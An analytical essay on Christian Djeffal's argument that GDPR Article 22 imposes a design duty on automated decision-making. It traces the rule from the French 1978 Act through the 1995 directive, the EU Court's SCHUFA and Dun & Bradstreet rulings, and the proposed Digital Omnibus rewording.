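# Christian Djeffal's reading of GDPR Article 22 on automated decisions

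## What Article 22 says and where it came from

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, limits fully automated decisions about people. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, argues that the article is a "law-by-design" obligation, meaning that whoever sets up a system for such decisions must build the rights, freedoms and interests of the people affected into its design, and that following a fixed list of rules is not enough. Christian Djeffal is a legal scholar who works on new technologies and has been a professor at the Technical University of Munich since July 2019.

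The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe it as an extension and refinement of a 1995 directive. Article 22 fits that description, since it has a direct predecessor in the directive. That predecessor goes back to a French Act of 1978.

### The four paragraphs

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. Software scores her application from her income and repayment record and sends a refusal within seconds, without an employee opening the file. The GDPR's term for her is the data subject, the person whose data the software processes. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible under the GDPR.

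Paragraph 1 of the article, which bears the heading *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives her the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's traits, such as creditworthiness. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, guidance from an EU research project, gives the end of a contract and the denial of a social benefit or a residence permit as examples of legal effects. For the other kind it follows the EU's data protection authorities, who ask whether the decision can seriously change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A refusal that keeps the applicant from buying a home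 would qualify on that test. (Lawyers dispute whether paragraph 1 is a ban or a right that she has to invoke.)

Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions to the right. The bank may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given her explicit consent. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception first, and would then have to explain why the contract needs a decision made without human involvement.

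Each exception comes with conditions. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, paragraph 3 obliges it to take "suitable measures to safeguard the data subject's rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". At the least, the applicant must be able to have a person at the bank step in, to state her point of view and to contest the refusal. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself lay down suitable measures, but Article 22 does not list any for this case. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* does not distinguish between these cases and says that the measures "may include" human intervention, although a bank that relies on contract or consent must offer it. Djeffal builds the argument about design on the words on suitable measures, the safeguards clause.

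Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin, which the GDPR calls special categories. Even where an exception applies, the bank may base the decision on such data only if the applicant has explicitly consented to their use or a substantial public interest, laid down in law, requires it. Suitable measures must be in place here too.

### The French Act of 1978

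Djeffal traces the rule to a French scandal. In early 1974 the public learned of SAFARI, a government project to link all public registers and files through a single identifier for each person. Vitalis recalls in *Informatique et liberté* that a *Le Monde* headline played on the acronym by calling the project a hunt for the French. The prime minister forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

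Djeffal does not cite the report of that commission, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), but it supports his view that the fear was about the future. The commission looked for actual cases in which computers had harmed people's freedoms and found few. It wrote that computing aroused more fear by what it could do than by what it did. Its members worried that the computer's reputation for never being wrong would lend authority to results based on bad data or bad reasoning. They therefore concluded that officials should use computers to inform and prepare decisions about people but make the decisions themselves, except where a decision has to be automatic anyway. In one of the report's examples, which is close to the loan case, a business owner is refused credit on the basis of a program he does not know and data he could not check. The commission also advised lawmakers to set goals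 for the users of computers and leave them the widest possible choice of means, which is close to the duty Djeffal found in Article 22 some 45 years later.

Under Article 2 of the government's bill of August 1976, no court or administrative decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour could rest solely on automated processing. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), in the version of 17 November 1977, already has the two-part rule that went into the Act of January 1978. Administrations and private bodies could not use automated processing as the sole basis for a decision. The rule for court decisions omits the word "sole", so a judge could not use such processing even as an aid.

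Djeffal presents this as a substantial widening, and for private companies and courts it was. He does not mention that the new wording also narrowed the rule. It covered only processing that yielded a definition of the person's "profile or personality". A computer that calculated wages fell outside the rule, as the commission had intended, because the commission regarded the mechanical application of precise rules to objective data as harmless.

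Djeffal draws on a 1977 French Senate report by Jacques Thyraud to explain the motives. Thyraud mentions "crime coefficients" in the United States, a forerunner of the software that now predicts reoffending for American courts. He granted that human decisions are "fallible", but feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The worry crossed party lines. In a rival bill introduced in the Senate in October 1977, Communist members warned that a computer could produce a stereotyped image of someone, contrary to what that person was really like.

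### From a French rule to a European one

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive because, as Hoofnagle and colleagues explain, it worried that differences between member states' data protection laws would hinder the internal market. The proposal copied the French rule for administrative and private decisions almost word for word but left out the rule for courts. Instead of forbidding such decisions, as the French Act did, it required member states to grant people a right "not to be subject to" them, with no exceptions. In its reasons, the Commission wrote that powerful institutions that judged people on their "data shadow" alone would shut them out of decisions.

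The European Parliament added exceptions, mainly for people who had asked for the assessment or consented to it. It also wanted to give people a right to learn and challenge "the information and arguments" behind an automated result that went against them. Neither idea survived in that form. The Commission's amended proposal of 1992 dropped consent. It allowed automated decisions in connection with a contract if the person got what he had asked for or if suitable measures safeguarded his "legitimate interests". It also allowed them where a law with its own safeguards authorised them. Djeffal credits this structure, a right followed by exceptions, to the Council, where the member states' governments sit, but the text in his own appendix is the Commission's.

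Article 15 of the directive, which the EU adopted in 1995, kept that structure. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", and it named creditworthiness as one of them. Under this rule a bank had to provide safeguards only if it refused a loan, since an applicant who was granted one had got what she wanted. The wording had softened since 1992, when the measures "must include" a chance for the person to defend his point of view. By 1995 this was only an example, introduced by "such as". Every member state now had to have a rule on automated decisions.

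In 2012 the Commission proposed the GDPR. Its proposal restored consent as a third exception and gave human intervention as an example of a safeguard. The Commission also wanted the power to specify by its own legal acts what "suitable measures" meant.

The European Parliament's 2014 version instead barred profiling with legal or significant effects from resting "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. It always required a human assessment, including an explanation of the decision. In the loan case, having an employee merely sign off the score would no longer have been enough. Djeffal calls this stricter than the French law. He is right about banks and public offices, but the French Act was stricter for courts.

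The compromise of 2016 dropped "predominantly", the compulsory human assessment and the Commission's power to specify suitable measures, so Article 22 leaves the choice of measures more open than the 2012 draft would have. It added three minimum rights, introduced by the words "at least", where the directive had given only an example of a safeguard. The contract exception now applies only if the decision is necessary for the contract, and a loan applicant has the same safeguards whether she is approved or refused. The clause on suitable measures, which had protected only "legitimate interests", now also protects "rights and freedoms". The European Parliament's draft had already used similar words, but only to describe the effects of profiling.

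Djeffal writes that the wording of the final text "leaves out profiling", which is wrong as stated because paragraph 1 contains the words "including profiling". The final text instead omits the directive's condition that the processing must serve to evaluate personal aspects.

### A ban that became a test?

Djeffal infers from this sequence that a general prohibition, aimed at a technology people feared but hardly had yet, became a rule that separates lawful from unlawful uses. He links the change to how lawmakers saw the technology. The Commission came to see benefits as well as risks, and did not want to hamper "the development of useful services".

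The texts support the later part of Djeffal's account better than the beginning. The French ban in the Act of 1978 was never general. It covered only judgments of human behaviour drawn from a profile, so it already had the kind of link to personal evaluation that Djeffal counts among the directive's refinements. Automated decision-making also already existed by then. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out that European cities had automatic traffic signals in the 1950s and that lawyers were soon debating the legal nature of the signals' decisions. Machines that judge a person's character or conduct were still to come in 1978, and on that narrower point the French commission's report and the Commission's papers agree with Djeffal. As late as 1992 the Commission wrote that misuse "may become a major problem in future".

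The shift from a ban to conditional permission was also complete by 1995, when the directive allowed exceptions and required suitable safeguards for them. The European Parliament tried to reverse part of this shift in 2014. The GDPR therefore did not invent the kind of rule that Djeffal describes. This matters for his thesis because, if a duty to take suitable measures is a duty about design, European law had contained something similar but weaker for two decades before the GDPR.

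Two changes made in 2016 do support Djeffal's reading. The directive required member states to provide for safeguards, whereas paragraph 3 directly requires the controller, who builds or buys the system, to "implement" them. The 2016 text also added "rights and freedoms" to the legitimate interests that must be protected, which Djeffal says one could see as a "major shift". That seems fair on the wording alone. To protect only an applicant's legitimate interests, a bank could perhaps just hear her side, but to protect her rights and freedoms it must also check, for instance, whether its score discriminates.

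### Beyond the EU

Djeffal also looked at countries outside the EU that belong to Convention 108, the data protection treaty concluded in 1981 by the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The treaty contains no rule on automated decisions, and its members' laws differed in 2020, the year his survey covers. Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule. Albania, Armenia, Monaco and others had stayed close to the directive of 1995. Djeffal lists Morocco, Senegal and Argentina as countries that followed the original French ban. For courts in Morocco and Senegal this is accurate, since both countries bar judges from using automated personality assessments even as an aid. For everyone else, the two countries' laws match a later version of the French rule, quoted in an Assemblée nationale paper, and exempt contract decisions on which the person could comment. A Moroccan bank could refuse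 a loan automatically if it let the applicant respond. Uruguay's rule was wider, because its first paragraph lacks the word "solely" and so seems to cover systems that merely support a human decision. People there could also demand the criteria of the assessment and information about the program. According to Djeffal, Switzerland let its government experiment with automated decisions on sensitive data, but the Swiss article in his appendix contains no such clause. Convention 108+, the modernised version of the treaty from 2018, gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It did not yet bind any state in 2020.

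## Djeffal's argument that Article 22 is a duty about design

Most law regulates the use of a finished technology. A law-by-design obligation, as Djeffal describes it, is meant to guide the process from within, at every stage from invention to use. In 2020, Djeffal thought hardly anyone had read Article 22 this way. He cites only one forerunner, a chapter by Moerel and Storm that mentions the design aspect "very briefly".

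### From the wording to the duty

Djeffal starts from the safeguards clause. It refers to rights, freedoms and legitimate interests without limiting them to data protection, so he reads it as covering all of them. He even includes group rights, if the system affects members of the group. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which protects the rights of "the data subject", in the singular.

The clause is also open-ended because the words "at least" introduce the three minimum rights, so a controller who grants all of them may still owe more. Djeffal adds that a recital contains further safeguards. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding. He cites Recital 73, but the relevant one is Recital 71, which adds specific information and an explanation of the decision.

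He then points out that Article 22 shares the word "measures" with Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, the GDPR's acknowledged design rule. Article 25 requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. The shared word is weak evidence, because the GDPR uses it in other places too. Article 12, for instance, requires "appropriate measures" to give people information in plain language. Recital 71 would have supported Djeffal's argument better. As Goodman and Flaxman (2016) note in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, the recital calls for technical and organisational measures from controllers and mentions the prevention of discriminatory effects. It therefore applies nearly the whole phrase from Article 25 to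 automated decisions.

Djeffal relies mainly on the principle of effectiveness, which EU lawyers call *effet utile*. Under this principle, if a rule allows several readings, interpreters should prefer one that achieves the rule's purpose. Djeffal takes the purpose of Article 22 to be protecting people from unjust automated decisions. How a system affects people's rights often depends on how it was built and on the organisation around it, and no list drawn up in advance can fit every design.

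Djeffal gives no example of such a defect, but Goodman and Flaxman do. They simulated a cautious lender whose software offers a loan only if the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying lies entirely above 90%. Every simulated applicant, white or non-white, had the same 95% chance of repaying. In datasets of 500 people, the software approved all the white applicants but rejected the non-white ones whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because having less data on them made its estimates less certain. A rejected applicant could ask for a human review, but the reviewer might well find nothing wrong with the calculation. To remove the unfairness, the lender has to change the decision rule or collect more data.

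The argument therefore depends on the word "suitable", although Djeffal does not put it that way. If a harm arises from a system's design, a measure that does not change the design is not suitable to prevent it. This version of the argument does not need the parallel with Article 25.

Djeffal reads the duty as requiring organisations to find out which rights and interests a planned system touches, weigh its good and bad effects, and keep doing so through every stage of design and use. This may be simple for familiar systems, but he thinks that for new uses of AI, even the impact assessment that Article 35 requires controllers to carry out before high-risk processing may not be enough. He wants a deeper inquiry, known as "responsible research and innovation", which examines a technology's effects on society while people are still developing it. This goes further than the text supports. Article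 35 already covers risks to rights and freedoms in general, and Djeffal does not explain what it leaves out or how a controller can tell that its system needs more.

Djeffal therefore rejects attempts to fix the content of the clause in advance. He grants that a list can usefully organise what people know about one class of applications, but he thinks a fixed list would "substantially hamper" the protection Article 22 gives. He criticises a German handbook, a German commentary and the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines are an odd target, because they present safeguards such as human intervention and a way to challenge the decision only as examples. They also recommend an impact assessment to controllers who are unsure which measures they need, which is close to Djeffal's own method.

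### The debt to Hildebrandt

Djeffal cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who coined the term "legal protection by design", for the idea of a legal duty about design. She worries that software increasingly determines what people can choose, and that they cannot argue with it as they can with a written rule. In *Saved by Design?*, Hildebrandt (2017) therefore wants developers to translate legal conditions into technical requirements, so that people can test and contest what the systems calculate. She uses "design" to mean the introduction and use of a technology as well as its engineering, and Djeffal adopts this definition.

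Neither Djeffal nor Hildebrandt wants software to enforce the law by itself. Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, calls that idea "legal by design" and considers it a contradiction in terms, because legal rules need interpretation and people must be able to disobey them. She gives Article 25 as her example of legal protection by design in the GDPR, and Djeffal adds Article 22.

Djeffal's version of the duty is also more flexible than Hildebrandt's. She holds that people must be able to test a system before they can contest its output, and suggests that the law might require open-source software for this reason. Djeffal treats transparency as one measure among several, and a controller may set it aside if another works better.

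### An invented example: housing benefit

In a hypothetical city, software decides applications for housing benefit. National law permits this, grants applicants the three minimum rights of paragraph 3, and otherwise requires the city to take suitable measures. The software compares the income on the form with last year's tax record and the rent with a table of local rents. If either differs by more than a set amount, the software rejects the application.

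A city that works through a checklist will name an official for rejected applicants to call, add a comment box to its website and set up a procedure for objections. It can do all this in the week before the launch without changing the software.

A design duty would require the city to ask, when it writes the specification, whom the software will wrongly reject. Seasonal workers are likely to be among them, since their income this spring may look nothing like last year's tax record. So are people who share a flat and pay a rent that does not fit the table. Some of them will not object, because they cannot understand the letter or have already moved out. The city could have the software request a payslip when the figures differ, or let it grant benefits but send every likely refusal to an official. It could also test the software on last year's applications before the launch and compare rejection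 rates between districts after it. None of these measures appears in paragraph 3, and they protect people's homes and equal treatment more than their data.

The city would also have to consider the benefits of automation. If the software pays most applicants in two days and officials took six weeks, returning to the old process would harm people too. Two cities could weigh these considerations differently and both comply, so a court would have to judge how well each city had weighed them.

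### The right to an explanation

Djeffal tests his reading on the best-known dispute about Article 22, which is whether people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They relied on the safeguards in Article 22 and on Articles 13 and 14, under which people must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could check whether an applicant from a minority is less likely to get a loan. Such an explanation is easy to give for a simple linear model and very hard to give for a neural network, so the right would influence which kind of model a company chose.

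Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, replied that explaining how a system works in general differs from giving the reasons for one decision. They found a right to the reasons only in Recital 71, which is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted that right in the article itself, and they inferred that lawmakers left it out on purpose. In their view, people had only a limited "right to be informed" about the system's general workings. They also argued that a controller who meets the minimum requirements in paragraph 3 acts lawfully. This is hard to reconcile with the words "at least", and they conceded that courts might later interpret "suitable measures" to require more.

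Djeffal thinks that no single answer fits all systems, and that one should ask whether transparency protects people better than other measures would. His example is software that looks for tax fraud by singling out addresses for closer review. Cheats could use explanations of its choices to learn how to avoid it. German tax law therefore keeps such systems secret, which Djeffal defends on grounds of fairness and tax justice. He suggests that independent oversight might protect taxpayers better than an explanation. However, the safeguards clause mentions only the interests of the data subject, and Djeffal does not show where Article 22 lets him weigh the interests of honest taxpayers against them.

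Five years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that there is a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

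The Court found the right in Article 15, which gives people access to their data and, like Articles 13 and 14, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It held that Article 15 covers the reasons for a particular decision, which Wachter and colleagues had doubted, because without those reasons a person cannot effectively contest the decision under Article 22. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex its system was. A court-appointed expert had wanted the woman to receive the mathematical formula, but the Court said that a formula alone would not be intelligible enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

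The ruling goes against Djeffal on the main point, because a controller whose decision falls under Article 22 cannot replace the explanation with another safeguard that it considers better. The Court's reasoning is closer to his, though, since it derived the right to an explanation from what people need to defend themselves and fitted the form of the explanation to that purpose. A controller can still invoke trade secrets, but it must then show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This looks a lot like the independent oversight Djeffal had in mind, except that the controller no longer weighs the competing interests.

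The Court rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state may not fix the result of the weighing of interests in advance. A tax office has a better argument for secrecy than a credit agency, because Article 23 of the GDPR allows laws to restrict the right of access for certain public aims, including taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. The secrecy of the German system may well survive on that basis, but it would then rest on Article 23 and a decision by the legislature, and would have little to do with Djeffal's reading of Article 22.

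It is also doubtful whether the tax software makes a "decision" in the sense of Article 22, since it picks out a case that an official then looks at. Djeffal calls this an automated decision without discussing the point, although he surveys the disputes over the term two pages later. If the selection merely prepares the official's work, Article 22 does not apply, and the example cannot test his reading of it. A review in the online journal Jotwell describes a general disconnect between the harm that such "upstream" automation can do and the scope of Article 22.

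Djeffal's description has become easier to defend since the Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026) argues from that ruling and from national cases that an intermediate output can count as a decision if it materially shapes what happens next. On this view, it matters whether being flagged changes a person's standing within a system and so her later opportunities. A flag that leads to a single tax audit with no finding probably does not change her standing, but one that stays on her file and brings an audit every year might.

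### Objections from the text

The safeguards clause appears only in the paragraphs on exceptions and on sensitive data, so it does not cover automated decisions in general. Djeffal could answer that every lawful decision of the kind described in paragraph 1 needs an exception and is therefore subject to the clause. That answer works if paragraph 1 is a ban. If it is only a right that people have to invoke, a company could run a system outside all three exceptions until somebody objected, and the clause would not bind it in the meantime. On either reading, the clause stops applying once an official genuinely reviews each case, so the city in the example could then keep its flawed software and have no obligations under Article 22.

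The clause also does not always bind the organisation that runs the system. When a law authorises the decision, as it normally will for public authorities, the duty falls on the legislature. The city in the example must take suitable measures only because the invented law requires it to, and the German tax office is in the same position. Djeffal's reading therefore fits a bank that relies on a contract better than it fits his own example.

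Djeffal concludes that Article 22 "requires developers" to include people's rights in the design process, but the article applies to controllers, and a firm that only sells scoring software to banks is usually not a controller. Earlier in his text he refers, more carefully, to organisations that plan to install a system. A bank can put legal requirements into its purchase contract, which is already part of design on Hildebrandt's broad definition, but this will achieve little if every vendor offers the same closed product. Article 25 also binds only controllers. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, expected flaws in that article to hinder its influence on how people develop information systems.

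Wachter and colleagues raise a difficulty for the right to an explanation that is more serious for Djeffal's reading. They write that it would be highly controversial to fine controllers without first making clear what they must do. Fines under the GDPR can reach 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher, and a duty to weigh everything that matters is extremely unclear. Djeffal does not discuss this. His best reply would probably be that Article 25 is hardly more precise, and that lawmakers accepted vagueness there.

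But Article 25 may make his construction unnecessary. It requires safeguards that "meet the requirements of this Regulation", and these include Article 22. A bank must therefore design its software so that people can contest a refusal, even if Article 22 itself has nothing to do with design. Loredan's student dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, takes this route. It derives from Article 25 a duty to plan for explanations from the start of development, and uses Article 22 mainly to determine which systems the duty covers. An advantage of this approach is that Article 25 states when the duty begins, which is when the controller chooses its means of processing. Article 22 sets no starting point, although the same lawmakers wrote an explicit design rule three articles later.

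Djeffal moved closer to Article 25 in *Art. 22 DSGVO als sozio-technische Gestaltungsnorm* (2021), where he reads Article 22 as a design norm in line with it. The two articles fit together, with Article 25 establishing when the duty applies. But Article 25 lets the controller take cost into account and concentrates on data protection principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary. Article 22's safeguards clause has no such allowance for cost and extends to "legitimate interests". The difference is not large, because Article 25 also mentions risks to rights and freedoms in general, but it would matter to an applicant who needs her housing benefit before the rent is due. Her interest in being paid on time has little to do with data protection, yet software that stops every application with a discrepancy can defeat it.

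## Which decisions the rule covers, and what the courts have since decided

A design duty in Article 22 applies only to the decisions the article covers, and lawyers have disagreed about which those are. Djeffal describes three disputes, over the legal nature of paragraph 1, the meaning of "decision" and the meaning of "significant". He expected courts or lawmakers to settle them and was more interested in laying out the possible answers than in choosing between them.

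### A ban or a right to be invoked

Everyone agrees, Djeffal writes, that paragraph 1 gives the individual a right. The dispute is about whether it also binds organisations when nobody complains.

Suppose a bank automates its loan decisions although none of the three exceptions applies. If paragraph 1 is a ban, the bank breaks the law with its first decision, and an authority can fine it even if the applicant suffered no harm. If paragraph 1 only grants a right, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the bank may run the system but must be able to decide without the software whenever an applicant demands this. The bank then breaks the law only if it refuses. Djeffal points out that companies might then ignore the rule and hope that few people use their rights.

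The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22 as a ban in its 2018 guidelines. It relied on Recital 71, which says that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, implying that they are not allowed otherwise. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the European Parliament's draft included a right to "object" to profiling and the final text does not use that verb. Most scholars agreed that Article 22 is a ban, and Thouvenin and colleagues found one Austrian and two Dutch courts that did too, although none gave reasons.

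Tosoni argued in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021) that people must invoke paragraph 1. Its wording and position support him, since it refers to a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, directly after the right to object. The same lawmakers wrote explicit bans elsewhere. Under Article 9, the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and the EU's directive on data protection in policing, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Thouvenin and Früh read Article 22 as a ban in 2018 but changed their minds in the article with Henseler, chiefly because of the rule's purpose and its fit with the planned AI Act.

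If Article 22 only gives people a right to object to automated decisions, its exception for explicit consent is hard to explain. Someone who does not mind an automated decision can choose not to object, so a bank would not need to ask for her explicit consent. Consent could at most stop her from objecting later, but the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time.

Djeffal calls it crucial whether Article 22(1) is an isolated individual right or a ban that forms part of a framework for all automated decisions, but he does not choose between the two readings. A design duty is possible on both readings but fits the ban better, because the people who plan a system need to know whether the rule applies long before any applicant can object.

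### What counts as a decision

Some German commentators want to limit the word "decision" to complex automated decisions, or to those based on an evaluation of someone's personality. Their motive is understandable, because a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal when the account is empty also makes a decision about a customer. The French commission of 1975 had already wanted to leave such mechanical rules unregulated. But reading an unwritten personality requirement into the GDPR restores a condition from the directive that lawmakers removed, and the requirement of a significant effect already excludes most trivial cases.

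Djeffal reports this criticism and explains that the narrow reading makes Article 22 a protection against profiling, while the broad reading makes it a general rule on when machines may decide about people. He doubts that the GDPR's restriction to personal data would narrow the broad reading much, because a meaningful decision about an individual nearly always involves information that identifies that person. He does not expressly pick a side, but his thesis depends on the broad reading. The hypothetical housing benefit software evaluates nobody's personality, so on the narrow reading the city would have no design duty under Article 22.

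The word "solely" causes a different problem, because a bank could have an employee approve every score without reading the file. According to the Working Party, the rule still applies unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Djeffal lists similar criteria from the literature, but also presents the opposing view that a human who takes part is accountable for the decision, whatever the software contributed. The drafting history gives that view some support, since the European Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing but did not succeed. However, the view would let any company avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click a button. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not allow this in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said that its staff had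 reviewed the cases, but it could not show that their part was more than symbolic.

Djeffal asks how far responsibility for automation extends when people are involved, but does not develop the question further. Binns and Veale, in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), showed that it is also unclear where in a process to look for the human. Suppose an employer's software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and recruiters read the other 100 applications with care. The recruiters exercise real judgment, but not over the 900 rejections. Early-stage software can also rule out outcomes for people whose files a human later reads, for example by labelling them as risky. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear and consistent answers for many such systems. Thouvenin and colleagues quote Binns and Veale's suggestion that the EU Court might "expand the notion" of a decision but replace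 the ban with a strong right to object or contest afterwards.

### Whether a favourable decision counts

Some authors hold that only a decision with negative effects can affect someone "significantly". The examples in Recital 71, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, support this reading. So does the German version of Article 22, whose verb, *beeinträchtigt*, suggests impairment, while the English "affects" is neutral. But all 24 language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so neither wording is decisive.

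The better arguments favour applying Article 22 to favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. The policing directive refers to an "adverse legal effect", whereas the GDPR refers only to "legal effects". The 1995 directive treated people separately if they had got the contract they asked for, and the GDPR dropped that distinction. Getting a loan approved can also be bad for the applicant, if the interest rate is high or she cannot afford the loan.

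For Djeffal, whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions depends on the purpose of the whole provision. The answer also affects how organisations would build their systems. The invented city, for example, could let its software grant housing benefit and send every likely refusal to an official. If only negative effects count, Article 22 does not apply to the software, because a human makes every decision that hurts someone. If favourable decisions count as well, the city still needs a law that authorises the automatic grants and provides suitable safeguards. The narrow reading would thus encourage a sensible design, but Article 22 would not require anyone to check whether the software sends the right people to the official.

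### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU Court ruled on some of these questions on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt, and sells the score to banks and other businesses. A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what data it had stored. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

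The applicant complained unsuccessfully to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, then sued the authority in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If SCHUFA merely prepared the decision, it had no obligations under Article 22 and did not have to explain the logic of its scoring. The lender had those obligations but could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court therefore asked whether the score was itself a "decision".

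The EU Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22(1) if the third party who receives the score "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Court listed three requirements in that paragraph. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, because Recital 71 says that the term may include "a measure". SCHUFA's calculation met the second requirement because it was automated profiling. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because lenders relied on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

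The Court also called paragraph 1 a "prohibition in principle" that applies without individuals having to invoke it. For practical purposes, this settled in only a few lines the dispute over whether the paragraph is a ban or a right. Like the Working Party, the Court relied on the exceptions and Recital 71, and it did not work through the arguments from the wording that Tosoni and others had made. Binns and Veale were half right, since the Court expanded the notion of a decision but kept the ban.

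The other disputes are only partly resolved. A credit score evaluates a personal aspect under any definition, so the Court did not have to say whether a mechanical comparison of numbers also counts. It listed three requirements without mentioning personality, which favours the broad reading. The Court did not explain how much human review at the bank would be enough. It placed the decision earlier in the process, at the scoring stage, but made the score's legal status depend on how the bank uses it. If bank staff really weigh the score against other evidence, the score is probably not a decision. SCHUFA may not know which of its customers do this, so it can hardly tell from its own software whether Article 22 applies. Because the case concerned a refused loan, the Court had no reason to rule on favourable decisions.

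Thouvenin and colleagues report that, before *SCHUFA*, the Austrian court in their survey treated a system that assessed unemployed people's job prospects as a mere support tool, which kept it outside Article 22. After *SCHUFA*, calling the system a support tool is not enough to exclude it, and a court would have to find out how strongly the employment office's staff relied on the assessment.

The ruling supports the broad reading that Djeffal had thought possible, and the Court reached it in the way he recommends, by asking which interpretation would make the protection effective. The Court did not rule on a design duty, but one passage comes close. It said that a national law authorising credit scoring must contain suitable measures, and drew on Recital 71 to say that these include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and technical and organisational measures. An agency can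 meet such requirements only when it builds or revises its model. The passage is good evidence for the modest part of Djeffal's thesis, that "suitable measures" include technical ones, but it does not show that controllers must weigh every right and interest a system might affect.

The ruling also partly answers the objection that Article 22 does not bind software developers. SCHUFA designs its own formula and is also the data controller, so the obligations now fall on the organisation that can change the formula.

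SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions, which is difficult because a credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores. The Court seriously doubted whether the German provision on scoring was a valid authorisation and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it.

### The proposed rewording of Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. A separate part, which postpones deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*.

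Under the Commission's text, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The text no longer grants a right "not to be subject to" automated decisions. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so the fact that an employee could have decided on a loan would no longer count against the bank.

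AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would make automated decisions easier. That is right about contracts, but the Commission's wording is no weaker than the present text on whether Article 22 is a ban or a right. A rule that something may happen "only where" certain conditions hold is a ban with exceptions, and it expresses the Court's decision in *SCHUFA* more clearly than the current paragraph 1 does.

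The member states' governments were divided about the change. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to remove it, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the change returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the new compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and keeps the wording about a right. The compromise leaves the three exceptions unchanged, but it moves to a recital the statement that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could take it. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to this part.

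On 21 October 2026 the governments' ambassadors agreed on the Council's position for the negotiations. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen, relying on the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still has its 2016 wording.

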